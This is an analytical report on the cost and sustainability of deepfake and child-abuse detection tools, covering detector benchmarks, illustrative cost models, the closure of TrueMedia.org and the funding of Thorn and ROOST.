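A detector whose AUC falls by half does no better than guessing, which scores 0.5. The best open-source image detector fell from 0.94 to 0.56. The overall fall reported for video looks too high, because the scores listed for the three video detectors fell by about 41% on average. Two of the three still did no better than chance.

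The commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, Chandra and colleagues' low estimate for trained human analysts. Users tended to submit files they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary sample of online media. The audio results may overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the unclear recordings.

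Even after retraining, the audio detectors had weaknesses that would matter a good deal to a newsroom. They were about 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, which forgers often add, and about 7 points less accurate on languages other than English. Fixing either problem means paying for more recordings and for people who can label them.

### Are paid detectors better than free ones?

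Nearly all of the gap between free and paid image detectors was easy to close. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, three graduate students, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), retrained ordinary image-recognition models, which anyone can download, on the images from Deepfake-Eval-2024. They mostly changed the training settings, such as how quickly the network adjusts. Their best models were 81% accurate, one percentage point below the best commercial detector.

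The comparison gave the free models an advantage. They were trained on 60% of the collection and tested on the other 40%, so their training data included fakes from the same year and sources as the test. The companies had no access to the test data. A score of 81% is also less impressive given that a detector that labelled every image fake would have scored 61%. The result shows that a small team with good recent examples can match a commercial product, but not that the team's detector would still match it a year later.

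A newer comparison, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), tested 36 systems on the same 100 images in July 2026. The systems included free detectors, used as downloaded, and general AI models that can read images, such as Claude and Gemini, which were asked for a verdict. The comparison ranked them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that calls everything fake.

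| Type of system | Number tested | Median MCC | Median AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial detection services | 5 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| General AI models | 7 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Open-source detectors | 24 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The typical commercial service was clearly ahead, but paying did not guarantee a good result. One open-source detector, DRCT, had a higher AUC than the commercial service Sightengine and all seven general models. Three of the five commercial services caught at most 35% of the fakes at the standard threshold, the score above which a system calls an image fake. Hive, for example, ranked images well and raised no false alarms, but caught only 30% of the fakes. A customer who knew this could lower the threshold to catch more.

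These figures come from 79 fakes and 21 real images, all chosen to be difficult. Each mistake on a real image raises a system's false-alarm rate by almost 5 percentage points. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once and calculated no confidence intervals, so small differences in rank mean little.

The two comparisons are consistent if a detector's performance depends more on the age of its training data than on its price. A downloaded detector that nobody has updated does badly, while an ordinary model trained on recent examples comes close to the best paid product. Chandra and colleagues similarly suggest that commercial detectors may do better mainly because their training data is well chosen. A charity or newsroom can copy open code for free but still has to pay for fresh data.

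### Paying people to make fakes and catch them

BitMind, a company that sells a detector, gets much of its fresh data from a permanent competition on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), some participants supply images and videos from the latest generators, and they earn more when these fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors. The test material changes about every four hours, and the best detector for each type of media takes the whole reward for its round.

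A detector's score depends on how well it separates real from fake and on how well its stated confidence matches its results:

score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

M is a rescaled version of the MCC, and B measures the quality of the confidence figures. Higher is better for both. A detector with 0.9 on each measure gets an overall score of 0.9. If B drops to 0.5, the overall score falls to 0.63, while the same drop in M would lower it to 0.71. Participants therefore lose more by being overconfident than by separating the files poorly. BitMind then extends the winning design and trains it further before selling it.

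Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind and were testing their own product. They ran successive versions on fixed sets of recent media. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. Unlike the November version, the later versions had been trained on other output from the generator families used in the test. The gains therefore show how much performance a detector recovers after an update, not that it can recognise output from generators missing from its training data. Some of the improvement may also come from better designs.

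The April version held up fairly well for a time. It caught 92% of fake images and 80% of fake videos from late June and early July 2026, and these rates changed little over the three weeks. The test stream contained no real media, so the result doesn't show how often the detector would have flagged real media as fake.

False alarms are the main difficulty with video. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, BitMind's April version had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial detector in the original test. That detector dated from December 2024, so BitMind had 16 more months to improve its own. But when Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that BitMind's detector flagged only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. At that setting, the detector would catch 24 fakes and wrongly flag 99 real videos, so about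 four in five alarms would be false.

The competition spreads the cost of keeping the tool current but does not remove it. Participants pay for their own computing and generators because they expect a reward, and they would have less reason to take part if the cryptocurrency lost much of its value. BitMind still needs staff to turn the winning entry into a product.

### A year's costs

Some yearly costs stay much the same however many people use the detector. Staff are usually the largest of these, and AI companies compete for the same engineers. The maker also pays for new examples and retraining. Other costs rise with use, such as the computing for each check and any fees to outside vendors. The amounts below are invented to show how the costs work.

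| Cost | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Six staff at $180,000 each, including benefits and payroll taxes | $1,080,000 a year |
| Collecting and labelling new examples | $300,000 a year |
| Computing for retraining and tests | $100,000 a year |
| Security, legal advice, accounts and other overheads | $120,000 a year |
| **Total fixed cost** | **$1,600,000 a year** |
| Computing for each check | $0.01 per item |

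The average cost of a check is the fixed cost divided by the number of items, plus the cost of processing one item:

average cost = F/N + c

Here F is $1.6 million, N is the number of items in a year and c is one cent.

| Items checked in a year | Average cost per item |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | $26.68 |
| 600,000 | $2.68 |
| 6 million | 27.7 cents |
| 60 million | 3.7 cents |

A small service spends almost all its money on staying ready to run checks. Halving the computing cost would save it half a cent on a check that costs $26.68. It could save far more by sharing engineers or training data with another organisation.

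One cent is a high estimate for a single image. The models that Castaneda and colleagues tested took 16–44 milliseconds per image on a powerful Nvidia chip. If that chip rents for $3 an hour, the slowest model costs less than a hundredth of a cent per image. Video costs more because the detector examines many frames. The operator of a lightly used service also pays for idle machines. Keeping the chip available all year would cost about $26,000, or 44 cents per item if the service checks 60,000 items a year.

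Fees to outside vendors are a problem for large free services. Suppose the maker in the example also sends every file to a commercial detector for a second opinion, at 21 cents a file. At 60,000 files, this adds $12,600 to the yearly bill, which is easy to absorb. At 60 million, it adds $12.6 million, almost eight times the fixed cost, though a customer that large could presumably negotiate a discount. High query fees also limited Chandra and colleagues, who ran only the best three commercial models for each type of media on their whole collection and tested the others on part of it.

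### What sellers charge, and whom they look for

Published prices for detection tools differ by a factor of about forty. Reality Defender, a New York company, sells two yearly plans through Amazon's software marketplace. Its page *Investigate suspicious audio, video + images in your browser* also lists a smaller plan at $399 for 1,000 scans a month. BitMind's *API Pricing* and AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing* list far lower prices.

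| Seller | Plan | Price per check if the customer uses all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | $399 for 1,000 scans a month | 40 cents, if the charge is monthly |
| Reality Defender | $10,800 a year for 36,000 scans | 30 cents |
| Reality Defender | $25,500 a year for 120,000 scans | 21 cents |
| AI or Not | $100 a month for 6,600 image checks | 1.5 cents |
| BitMind | $100 a month for 10,000 or more requests | 1 cent or less |

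Reality Defender's plans cover audio, video and images and give analysts supporting detail, while the AI or Not figure is for images only. For comparison, Hive charges 50 cents to moderate 1,000 pieces of text, or 0.05 cents each.

The maker in the example would need 154 customers on the $10,800 plan to cover its costs, if they all used their full allowance. On the $25,500 plan it would need only 66. At 1.5 cents a check, it would need about 107 million checks a year even if computing were free. A seller can therefore cover its costs with a modest number of large contracts or a very large number of checks, but newsrooms don't provide either.

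A bank can run a check every time someone opens an account by video, and one missed fake can cost it a large sum. The bank also controls the software that records the call, so the detector receives a fresher and more predictable file than one that has passed through several social networks. A newsroom runs fewer checks, sends files that are harder to analyse, and asks the seller for help with disputed results more often.

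In *Reality Defender Launches Free Access to Deepfake Detection API*, Colman describes Reality Defender's customers as Fortune 500 firms and government agencies. The company's *Deepfake Detection with Two Lines of Code* adds large banks and media organisations, so some news companies evidently pay, though they are more likely to be large broadcasters than local papers.

Small users can benefit when a seller concentrates on rich customers. A newsroom that takes the $399 plan and checks 50 files a month pays about $8 a file. That is a lot for a local paper, but far less than the $26.68 a file that a small separate service would have to spend, because other customers cover most of the seller's fixed cost. Companies can also give away a little use at almost no expense, as BitMind does with 100 free requests a month.

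But the seller decides how much to give away, and may have business reasons to change it. Since November 2026, Reality Defender's free plan has covered 50 images a month but no audio or video, which a newsroom would need to check a politician's speech. The seller also chooses which fakes to prepare for. If banks provide most of its income, it has good reason to update the detector for forged video calls before improving its results on songs, street noise or less common languages.

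### Tools that stay useful for longer

Programs that look for known files, such as PhotoDNA, are mostly unaffected by this decay, because a new generator does not change the digital fingerprint of an old image. The fingerprint also still matches after moderate resizing and compression, since its designers expected people to copy and repost the files.

A system that detects known abuse images by their fingerprints still has running costs. Someone has to review newly discovered images, add their fingerprints to the list, protect the list and deal with mistaken matches. The amount of work depends on how many new images investigators find, and each addition remains useful for years. Classifiers that look for new abuse images don't last as long, because AI-generated images can make them outdated, much as they can a deepfake detector.

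Marking a file when it is created is another way to avoid guessing later. A camera or generator can attach a signed record of the file's origin or hide a watermark in it. This moves much of the upkeep to the companies that make cameras and generators. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that marking doesn't help with the unmarked files already in circulation, and Richings and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to remove or imitate watermarks.

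Evaluations of AI models keep costing money because each new model needs a new round of testing, even if the old tests still work. Stronger models also make old tests too easy, and if the questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memorization. Evaluators then have to pay specialists to write harder tasks and keep them secret.

Long tasks make evaluation more expensive. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, runs each five times and spends $20 on computing per run. The computing costs $10,000. To learn how hard the tasks are, the evaluator also pays experts $100 an hour to attempt each one once. The experts cost $80,000 if each task takes eight hours and $400,000 if each takes 40. The evaluator can reuse those human results for later models only until the tasks become too easy.

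An evaluator also spreads its fixed costs over few tests. If those costs were $1.6 million a year, the same as the detector company's, and it had 20 models to test, it would spend $80,000 on each model before paying for computing. Cheaper chips would barely reduce the cost per model, because most of the money goes to people who design the tests and read through what the model did.

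## Why did the free deepfake detector TrueMedia close?

TrueMedia.org, a non-profit in Seattle, ran a free deepfake detector during the 2024 elections and closed it in January 2025. Its founder had planned to run it only for the election year, and it didn't have the money for a second. The team then published its code, and Georgetown University took over the project. Almost two years after the closure, the public still has to apply for access to the detector.

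### One donor and one election

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had led the Allen Institute for AI, started TrueMedia after he and other AI experts met President Biden in 2023. He feared that deepfakes could sway voters or discourage them from voting. Price (2024), in *Q&A*, quotes his estimate that about two billion people would vote the following year, many of them in close elections.

Etzioni had already founded and sold several technology companies, so he knew how to raise money from investors. This time he wanted a tool that journalists, fact-checkers and the public could use for free. "We're not trying to make a dime here," he told Marketplace in *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024).

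TrueMedia's public purpose helped its founder recruit engineers. In *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, Kim describes joining as the first machine-learning engineer after decades in profit-driven ventures, to give at least a year to "a higher cause". Another engineer, Michael Bayne, built the service's infrastructure without pay, which few engineers would do for a company in which they held no shares. This fits Hwang and Lund's view that a sincere purpose motivates staff.

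TrueMedia's money came from Camp.org, the foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. When TrueMedia launched in January 2024, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described it as a multimillion-dollar project whose home page counted down to the US election. When asked about plans beyond 2024, Etzioni said TrueMedia first had to prove itself in the accuracy of its verdicts and its effect on the election.

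### How the service worked

Kim's team started in December 2023 by running every deepfake detector it could find on the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept the most promising ones, trained them further and had a working product within three months. GeekWire reported six in-house models, while Kim mentioned eight in daily use.

A user pasted a link to a social media post or uploaded a file. TrueMedia's software fetched the video, image or recording and passed it to ten or more models, some its own and some from companies such as Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity. It combined their outputs in a vote that accounted for each model's confidence, and the user had a result within a minute or two. TrueMedia also employed human analysts to verify results.

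TrueMedia gave journalists and fact-checkers access in April 2024. According to GeekWire, it controlled who could use the tool partly to stop forgers from learning how to evade it. TrueMedia opened the service to everyone on 18 September, as it announced in *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024). By the time it closed, a team of about 15, including volunteers and interns, had analysed more than 60,000 items.

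Etzioni put the tool's accuracy at over 90%. Kim reports that, among user-uploaded videos the models had not seen before, about 92% of those the system flagged as fake were fake, but it missed roughly a quarter of the fakes. The tool's effect on the election is much harder to judge, because the number of items analysed measures only how much people used it.

### What a year cost

TrueMedia's tax return for 2024, which Siviq republishes, records $3.0 million in gifts and $94,000 in revenue from deepfake detection. The organisation spent $2.7 million.

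| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1,150,000 | 43% |
| Outside services | $675,000 | 25% |
| Office space | $193,000 | 7% |
| "Partners" | $188,000 | 7% |
| Information technology | $185,000 | 7% |
| Advertising, travel, insurance and other costs | $285,000 | 11% |

The total comes to about $45 for each of the 60,000 items checked. Much of the money went into building the tool, so a second year might have been cheaper, and the cost per check would have fallen if more people had used it.

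Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of maintaining the service contributed to the decision to close. Computing was probably a small part of that cost, since information technology accounted for only 7% of spending. The item labelled "Partners" may cover payments to the companies whose detectors TrueMedia used, but the two items together come to only 14%. Most of the money was spent on people. The service would have needed them for as long as it ran, because detectors become less accurate as new generators appear.

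TrueMedia ended 2024 with $443,000 in reserves, enough to operate for about two months at that year's rate of spending. Halving the cost of staff and outside services would have extended this to only three months. Its earned revenue would have covered less than two weeks of spending.

### A planned end, with little money to postpone it

In its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), TrueMedia said it had accomplished its mission. The notice was dated 7 January, and users had until 13 January to download their records. Etzioni called the closure "a natural ending point" for a project conceived for 2024.

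Etzioni also admitted that he had overestimated the scale of the threat. TrueMedia had predicted a "tsunami of disinformation", but the deepfakes that appeared, though plentiful, fell short of that. He still thought society was unprepared for a large, coordinated attack, but donors who had paid to protect one election from large numbers of deepfakes now had less reason to fund another year.

The team had considered raising more money or becoming a company, but Etzioni said this did not fit its charter. The mission on its tax return was to share the tool free with users around the world, which a company that relied on subscriptions could hardly do. The charter did not rule out all sales, since TrueMedia had earned $94,000 from them, and the board could perhaps have looked for paying customers to subsidise free users.

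Kim's experience suggests that such customers would have been hard to find. TrueMedia ran a pilot with a leading social media company, which set aside a surprisingly small budget for it. Kim concluded that social networks were ambivalent about detection because deepfakes can entertain users and keep them on the site. The networks could also rely on users to correct false posts for free. In Kim's view, the real threat was scams aimed at individuals, such as fake emergency calls asking for money, where no crowd of users can check the claim. TrueMedia had built its service around political fakes, so its low sales are weak evidence of what banks would pay.

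All of these explanations come from Etzioni and his team, who had reason to say that the mission was complete rather than that money was short. GeekWire, which reported most of them, had disclosed at the launch that Etzioni's family was funding an internship programme at GeekWire. Still, other evidence supports a planned end. TrueMedia reported no spending on fundraising in 2024, which would be odd for an organisation trying to survive into 2025. Camp.org, its only known donor, now supports the work at Georgetown, so it had not turned against the project. Etzioni was also ready to move on and told GeekWire that his next venture would be for-profit.

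Etzioni seems to have once had bigger plans for TrueMedia. In April 2024 he was talking about a browser extension and about building the detector into social networks. Another $3 million might have kept the service open, but there is no sign that he asked a donor for it and was refused. The case is therefore only weak evidence that donors won't pay for upkeep.

TrueMedia's legal status would have complicated a wider appeal for donations. According to both its tax return and Cause IQ's *Truemediaorg*, the main organisation was a 501(c)(4), a category for social-welfare groups, and could not receive tax-deductible gifts. Its donation page, *Support TrueMedia.org*, nevertheless described it as a 501(c)(3) charity. Its sister organisation, the TrueMedia Educational Foundation, was a 501(c)(3) and could have collected deductible donations.

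### What the open release saved

Two weeks after closing, TrueMedia announced in *Open source release* (2025) that it was publishing its detection models, its web application and a program that answered requests for checks on X. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. A team member wrote in *Open sourcing TrueMedia.org's contributions* (2025) that sharing the work felt like "the perfect end to the organization".

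The release left out the models' weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training, so anyone using the code would still have to train the detector. According to *TrueMedia.org ML Models Collection* (2025), the team had not shared the weights with anyone by 3 February 2025 because it was still working out how to prevent misuse. Researchers who wanted them had to apply by email and explain their purpose. GenConViT, the model that Kim rated best for video, came under a different licence from the rest.

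The team had good reason to be cautious about publishing everything. A forger who has a detector's weights can keep altering a fake until the detector labels it real, which could make the detector less useful to the people who rely on it. Most open-source software doesn't have this problem.

The data has probably been the most useful part of the release. Other teams have since trained and tested detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, the dataset that Chandra and colleagues published. But all of its fakes date from 2024 or earlier, and there was no longer a public service to gather new ones.

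To restart the service, a new operator would have to arrange detection services, storage, a database and a system for user accounts, according to the instructions in *deepfake-app*, the published code for the website. TrueMedia's arrangements with commercial vendors did not come with the code. The former team offers no support and accepts no corrections.

Even the part that fetches media from social networks needs regular attention, because each network delivers its videos differently, changes its systems from time to time and may try to block automated downloads. TrueMedia had to drop YouTube because of YouTube's terms of service. It had also run its models on servers from OctoAI, whose service ended after Nvidia bought the company, so the original team would have had to find a new host even if TrueMedia had stayed open.

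Publishing the code made it cheaper to start again, but it did not keep TrueMedia available to the people who used it. Other people's open code had helped TrueMedia's small team build a product in three months. Its successor still had to find engineers, fresh data and someone to pay for them.

### The revival at Georgetown

TrueMedia's successor was Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. The school's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School* names Lisa Singh and Michelle De Mooy as the project's overseers. Sejin Paik, TrueMedia's product manager, moved with the project, bringing knowledge of its users and product that Georgetown could not have got from the code alone. The open licence made the transfer simpler, but TrueMedia could also have given the university its code privately.

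TrueMedia now says on its *About* page that Georgetown became involved in December 2025, as the original non-profit prepared to close. That date is too late, because the service closed in January 2025 and GeekWire reported the takeover later that year, with a relaunch promised by the end of the year. The correct date is probably December 2024. Georgetown may have become involved then, but it announced the takeover in 2025, after the service had gone offline.

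The relaunch has been slow. Visitors to TrueMedia's home page must still request access to a test version, and TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes a closed trial with a waiting list. People who get in can check whether an image or audio recording is fake and whether a piece of text is true. Several detectors and a team of human analysts contribute to the result. Neither page offers video checks, which the 2024 service provided. TrueMedia's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in June, also limits the service to people in the United States, while the original was meant for users everywhere.

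A newsroom that needs to check a suspicious video on deadline can't rely on TrueMedia today. Georgetown has kept the research going with professors, programmers, students and volunteers who label media. That may suit a university better than running a public service around the clock, and not everyone on the project depends on a single year's donation.

### What Etzioni did next

Etzioni co-founded Vercept, a Seattle company that built an AI agent to operate a computer for its user. Vercept raised $16 million in a round that closed in January 2025, the month TrueMedia shut down, and later reported raising more than $50 million in total. Donations to TrueMedia in all of 2024 came to less than a fifth of Vercept's first round.

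In 2026 Anthropic bought Vercept to improve Claude's ability to use computers, and Vercept told its customers its product would shut down in 30 days. Etzioni told GeekWire that he had made a positive return but was disappointed that the company was "basically throwing in the towel" after little more than a year.

Etzioni's non-profit, TrueMedia, and his company, Vercept, both withdrew their products within about a year of launch, even though Vercept had far more money. Their products were very different, and two cases can't show which legal form keeps a tool running longer. The legal form did affect who benefited at the end. Vercept's technology went to Anthropic and at least one investor made money, while TrueMedia's code went to anyone who wanted it.

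## Can a non-profit pay for its tools through sales or industry contributions?

Sales covered very little of TrueMedia's spending. Other non-profits have found steadier funding for tools that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thorn, in California, earns millions of dollars a year by licensing its software to online platforms. ROOST gives its software away and relies on technology companies and foundations for money. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, charges its members a yearly fee.

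### What Thorn sells

Thorn started in 2009 and relied on donations for most of its first decade. ProPublica's *Thorn*, a summary of its tax filings, shows no income from sales between 2011 and 2017. In 2019 Thorn launched Safer, which uses hashes (digital fingerprints) and classifiers to check pictures and videos uploaded to a platform. Thorn added a classifier for sexual blackmail and other abuse in messages in 2024, and grooming detection in 2025. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Vimeo, Patreon, Slack and Bluesky among the customers.

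In 2025, 86 companies used Thorn's detection products, 43% more than the year before, according to Thorn's *2025 Impact*. They ran about 415 billion files through Safer, more than in all previous years together. Safer flagged 5.3 million of them, or about one in 78,000. About 1.5 million of the flagged files matched known material, and the other 3.8 million were classifier predictions that moderators still had to check.

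At this volume, the average price of a check must be tiny. Thorn's total revenue in 2024 was $16.4 million. Even if Safer alone had earned that much in 2025, customers would have paid about 0.004 cents a file, while BitMind charges up to a cent for a deepfake check. Comparing hashes takes very little computing, so Safer's customers are mostly paying for an up-to-date database, good classifiers and the people who maintain them. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that in 2025 the database grew by 1.6 million image hashes, to 6.3 million, and by 50 million video hashes, to 64 million.

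Thorn also sells Safer through Hive, a moderation company whose customers used it to check nearly 4.3 billion files in 2025. Selling through another company lets a non-profit reach buyers without hiring a large sales team, though the reseller will normally want a share of the price.

### How much of Thorn's spending do sales cover?

The table gives Thorn's finances in millions of dollars. "Sales" is the program service revenue on the tax form, which probably includes payments for Thorn's police tools as well as Safer.

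| Year | Contributions | Sales | Total revenue | Spending | Sales as a share of spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.7 | 0.26 | 62.0 | 10.1 | 3% | 58.3 |
| 2020 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 10% | 54.7 |
| 2021 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 19.1 | 19.6 | 20% | 53.8 |
| 2022 | 9.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 20% | 44.5 |
| 2023 | – | – | 15.8 | 24.6 | – | 36.0 |
| 2024 | – | – | 16.4 | 21.8 | – | 30.5 |

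The split between contributions and sales comes from ProPublica, whose figures end in 2022. Grantable's *Thorn*, which also draws on the filings, gives only totals for the last two years.

Thorn's sales made up 33% of its revenue in 2022 but covered only 20% of its spending, because it spent $9.3 million more than it took in. The share of spending that sales cover is the better measure of whether they could keep the work going. That share stopped rising in 2022, when sales grew by $1.0 million and spending by $4.4 million.

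The contributions recorded in 2019 distort the whole series because they came to $61.7 million, about six times what Thorn spent that year. Multi-year pledges may explain the total, since US accounting rules have a charity count a firm pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years. Thorn's balance sheet is consistent with this, as donors still owed it $25.5 million in pledges and grants at the end of 2020 and $16.1 million a year later, according to Civic Intelligence's *Thorn*.

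Thorn's losses since 2019 look worse than they were, because it was partly spending money it had already counted as revenue. From 2019 to 2024 it took in $140.8 million and spent $116.6 million. Without the 2019 contributions, it would have fallen $37.5 million short, so sales and ordinary giving were not enough to support an organisation of this size. Measuring from 2019 also exaggerates the shift towards sales, which made up 6% of revenue in 2018, 0.4% in 2019 and 33% in 2022.

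Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that donors will give less as a non-profit's other income grows. Contributions to Thorn did fall by $3.5 million in 2022 while its sales rose, but this is only one year, and it came so soon after an exceptional gift that it can't test the prediction.

### How long could Thorn keep going?

Thorn ended 2024 with assets of $32.7 million, or $30.5 million after debts. It lost $5.4 million that year and $8.9 million in 2023. Its reserves would last a little over five and a half years at the 2024 rate, or less than three and a half at the 2023 rate.

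Thorn may not be free to spend all of this money as it likes. At the end of 2021, donors had restricted $15.3 million of its $53.8 million in net assets to particular purposes or later years. If all income stopped and none of the 2024 reserves were restricted, they would cover about 17 months of spending, still far more than TrueMedia's two months.

Thorn cut its loss in 2024 mainly by spending $2.9 million less. Its revenue rose by $0.6 million, nearly all of it from investment income, while sales and donations together were almost flat. Investment income depends on Thorn's reserves, so it will tend to shrink as Thorn uses them up.

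### Does Safer pay for itself?

Sales could cover the cost of Safer without covering all of Thorn's other work. In unaudited figures, Thorn reports that earned revenue pays for all of its platform-safety work, which includes Safer, and for 66% of its work on tools for police investigators. The same figures show donations paying for all of its research on young people's experiences online and all of what it calls technical innovation.

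This division makes Safer look more self-sufficient than it is, because donors pay for some of the retraining that keeps it accurate. Thorn's technical-innovation team built the grooming detector that Safer's customers now use, and its machine-learning engineers produced more than 220 model versions in 2025. If the platform-safety budget included its share of that work, sales might not cover it.

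A company would have to recover those costs from customers or investors. Thorn's donors are subsidising platforms, some of which could probably afford to pay more. The donors may still be getting good value, since a cheaper detector attracts more platforms and the same models help police find children. But a founder who copies Thorn may find that licence fees don't pay for research.

### Selling scanners and arguing for scanning rules

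In 2022 the EU proposed a law that would require platforms to detect, report and remove CSAM. Opponents call it "Chat Control" because it could lead platforms to scan private messages. Journalists and privacy campaigners have criticised Thorn for supporting European scanning rules while selling software that platforms could use to comply with them.

Thorn has tried to influence policy. Its tax filing for 2021 reports lobbying and a payment of $365,780 to Finsbury Glover Hering Europe, a Berlin advisory firm, but does not specify what the advice was about. Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president of the European Commission, sits on Thorn's board without pay. Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources and Tools* (2020), a page it keeps updating for customers of its product Safer, also promotes an article warning that a legal gap in Europe threatened platforms' ability to detect CSAM. In July 2026 the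 EU allowed platforms to scan chats until 2028 while lawmakers work on longer-term rules, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

Thorn describes its policy work as sharing expertise so that officials in the US, UK and EU can "make informed decisions", and presents sales as one part of a funding model that serves children's safety. This defence has some merit, because Thorn has no shareholders who would profit from a scanning law, and it worked against child exploitation for about a decade before it launched Safer. It would probably have supported the rules even with nothing to sell. But a law that brought in customers would let Thorn hire more people and gain influence, so its non-profit status does not remove the conflict of interest.

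The conflict matters most when lawmakers ask how accurate the software is. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter arguing that tools for detecting CSAM and grooming can't be relied on, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Suppose a classifier scans 10 billion private pictures a year and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Reviewers would see 100,000 innocent pictures a year. If the true error rate were ten times higher, they would see a million. Lawmakers need a good estimate of that rate, and they should not have to rely on the seller for it.

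### Why companies paid for ROOST

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, grew out of a problem with commercial suppliers. Discord, a chat platform, was a customer of Smyte, a start-up that scanned posts for abuse and spam. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). Discord then had to build its own tools, although other platforms had already built similar ones. With open-source software, a platform can keep running its copy even if the maker closes or is sold.

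ROOST launched at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 with more than $27 million. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord, the games platform Roblox and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The money was for its first four years, according to Maginative's *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*. That comes to about $6.8 million a year, less than a third of what Thorn spent in 2024. ROOST later put the total at $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions", so some of it may have been code or staff time, which ROOST can't use to pay salaries.

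ROOST has released two main programs, and both reached version 1.0 in 2026:

- **Osprey** lets a platform write rules to catch abuse as it happens, for instance by stopping hundreds of new accounts from posting the same link. Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix use it, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. It processes more than 50 million events a day.
- **Coop** gives moderators a place to review flagged posts, record their decisions and report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. Kyodo, a platform with a small safety team, is one of its users.

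ROOST also distributes safety models from other makers, including Roblox, OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral. ROOST's tools don't all replace what Thorn sells. Bluesky uses both Osprey and Thorn's Safer, because a platform needs a good detector as well as software to act on what the detector finds.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for new abuse images that works inside Coop. It is free to organisations that OpenAI approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that such classifiers had often been too expensive for smaller organisations.

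A free classifier helps those organisations, but if some of Thorn's customers switch to it, Thorn's remaining customers or its donors will have to cover more of its fixed costs. Thorn still has an advantage in text and in video, on which OpenAI has not tested its classifier. Customers may also hesitate to rely on the free classifier because OpenAI decides who may use it and could withdraw it, which would leave a small platform in much the same position as Smyte's customers.

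### Companies that benefit without paying

A company can use ROOST's software without giving ROOST anything. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing from the partners at launch, and ROOST still doesn't list them on its home page. Companies that aren't partners can still contribute to the field. Meta, for example, lets others use its own tool for finding copies of banned posts.

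A simple example shows why some companies pay anyway. Suppose shared software costs C = $7 million a year and saves each large platform V = $3 million a year in engineering. If n platforms split the cost, each of them gains:

gain = V − C/n

| Platforms that pay | Cost to each | Gain to each payer | Gain to a platform that uses it for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.75 million | $1.25 million | $3 million |
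| 3 | $2.33 million | $0.67 million | $3 million |
| 2 | $3.5 million | −$0.5 million | $3 million, while it lasts |

If four platforms pay, any one of them could leave and save $1.75 million, because the other three would still find the software worth its price. Once only three pay, each has a reason to stay, because the arrangement would end if any of them left. If there were 20 such platforms, the software would save them a total of $60 million a year, yet three might end up paying for all of it. An arrangement like this can survive free-riding, but a single budget cut could end it because it needs all three payers.

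ROOST has ways to make paying more attractive. Its partners agreed to use the tools and to contribute code. A platform that improves Osprey for its own use has good reason to share the change, because otherwise its engineers must reapply it to each new version. Supporters may also hope to influence what ROOST builds next.

Free users cost ROOST little because they run the software on their own machines, and ROOST set out to help users such as volunteer forums that pay nothing. The danger is that large platforms that could pay will wait for others to do so, particularly once the founding money runs out, which will be in early 2029 if the four years began at the launch.

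### Can ROOST's funders steer its work?

When ROOST launched, Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, explained its aims to Platformer, so at least one funder was closely involved from the start. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* (December 2025), ROOST's president, François, introduced seven directors who would keep the organisation independent. They included Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Only one, Vincent Courson of Google, worked for a founding company. Another, Jamil Jaffer, was a partner at a venture firm that invests in online safety. ROOST has since added three directors, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

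Google can't outvote the other directors, but a funder can also influence priorities by declining to renew its support or by choosing which code to donate. Roblox gave ROOST a model that detects abuse in audio clips, which is a problem in Roblox's own games. A large company is less likely to contribute a tool that only small forums need. None of this shows that a funder has blocked a project. ROOST's first priority was finding CSAM, a goal that the companies and the public largely share.

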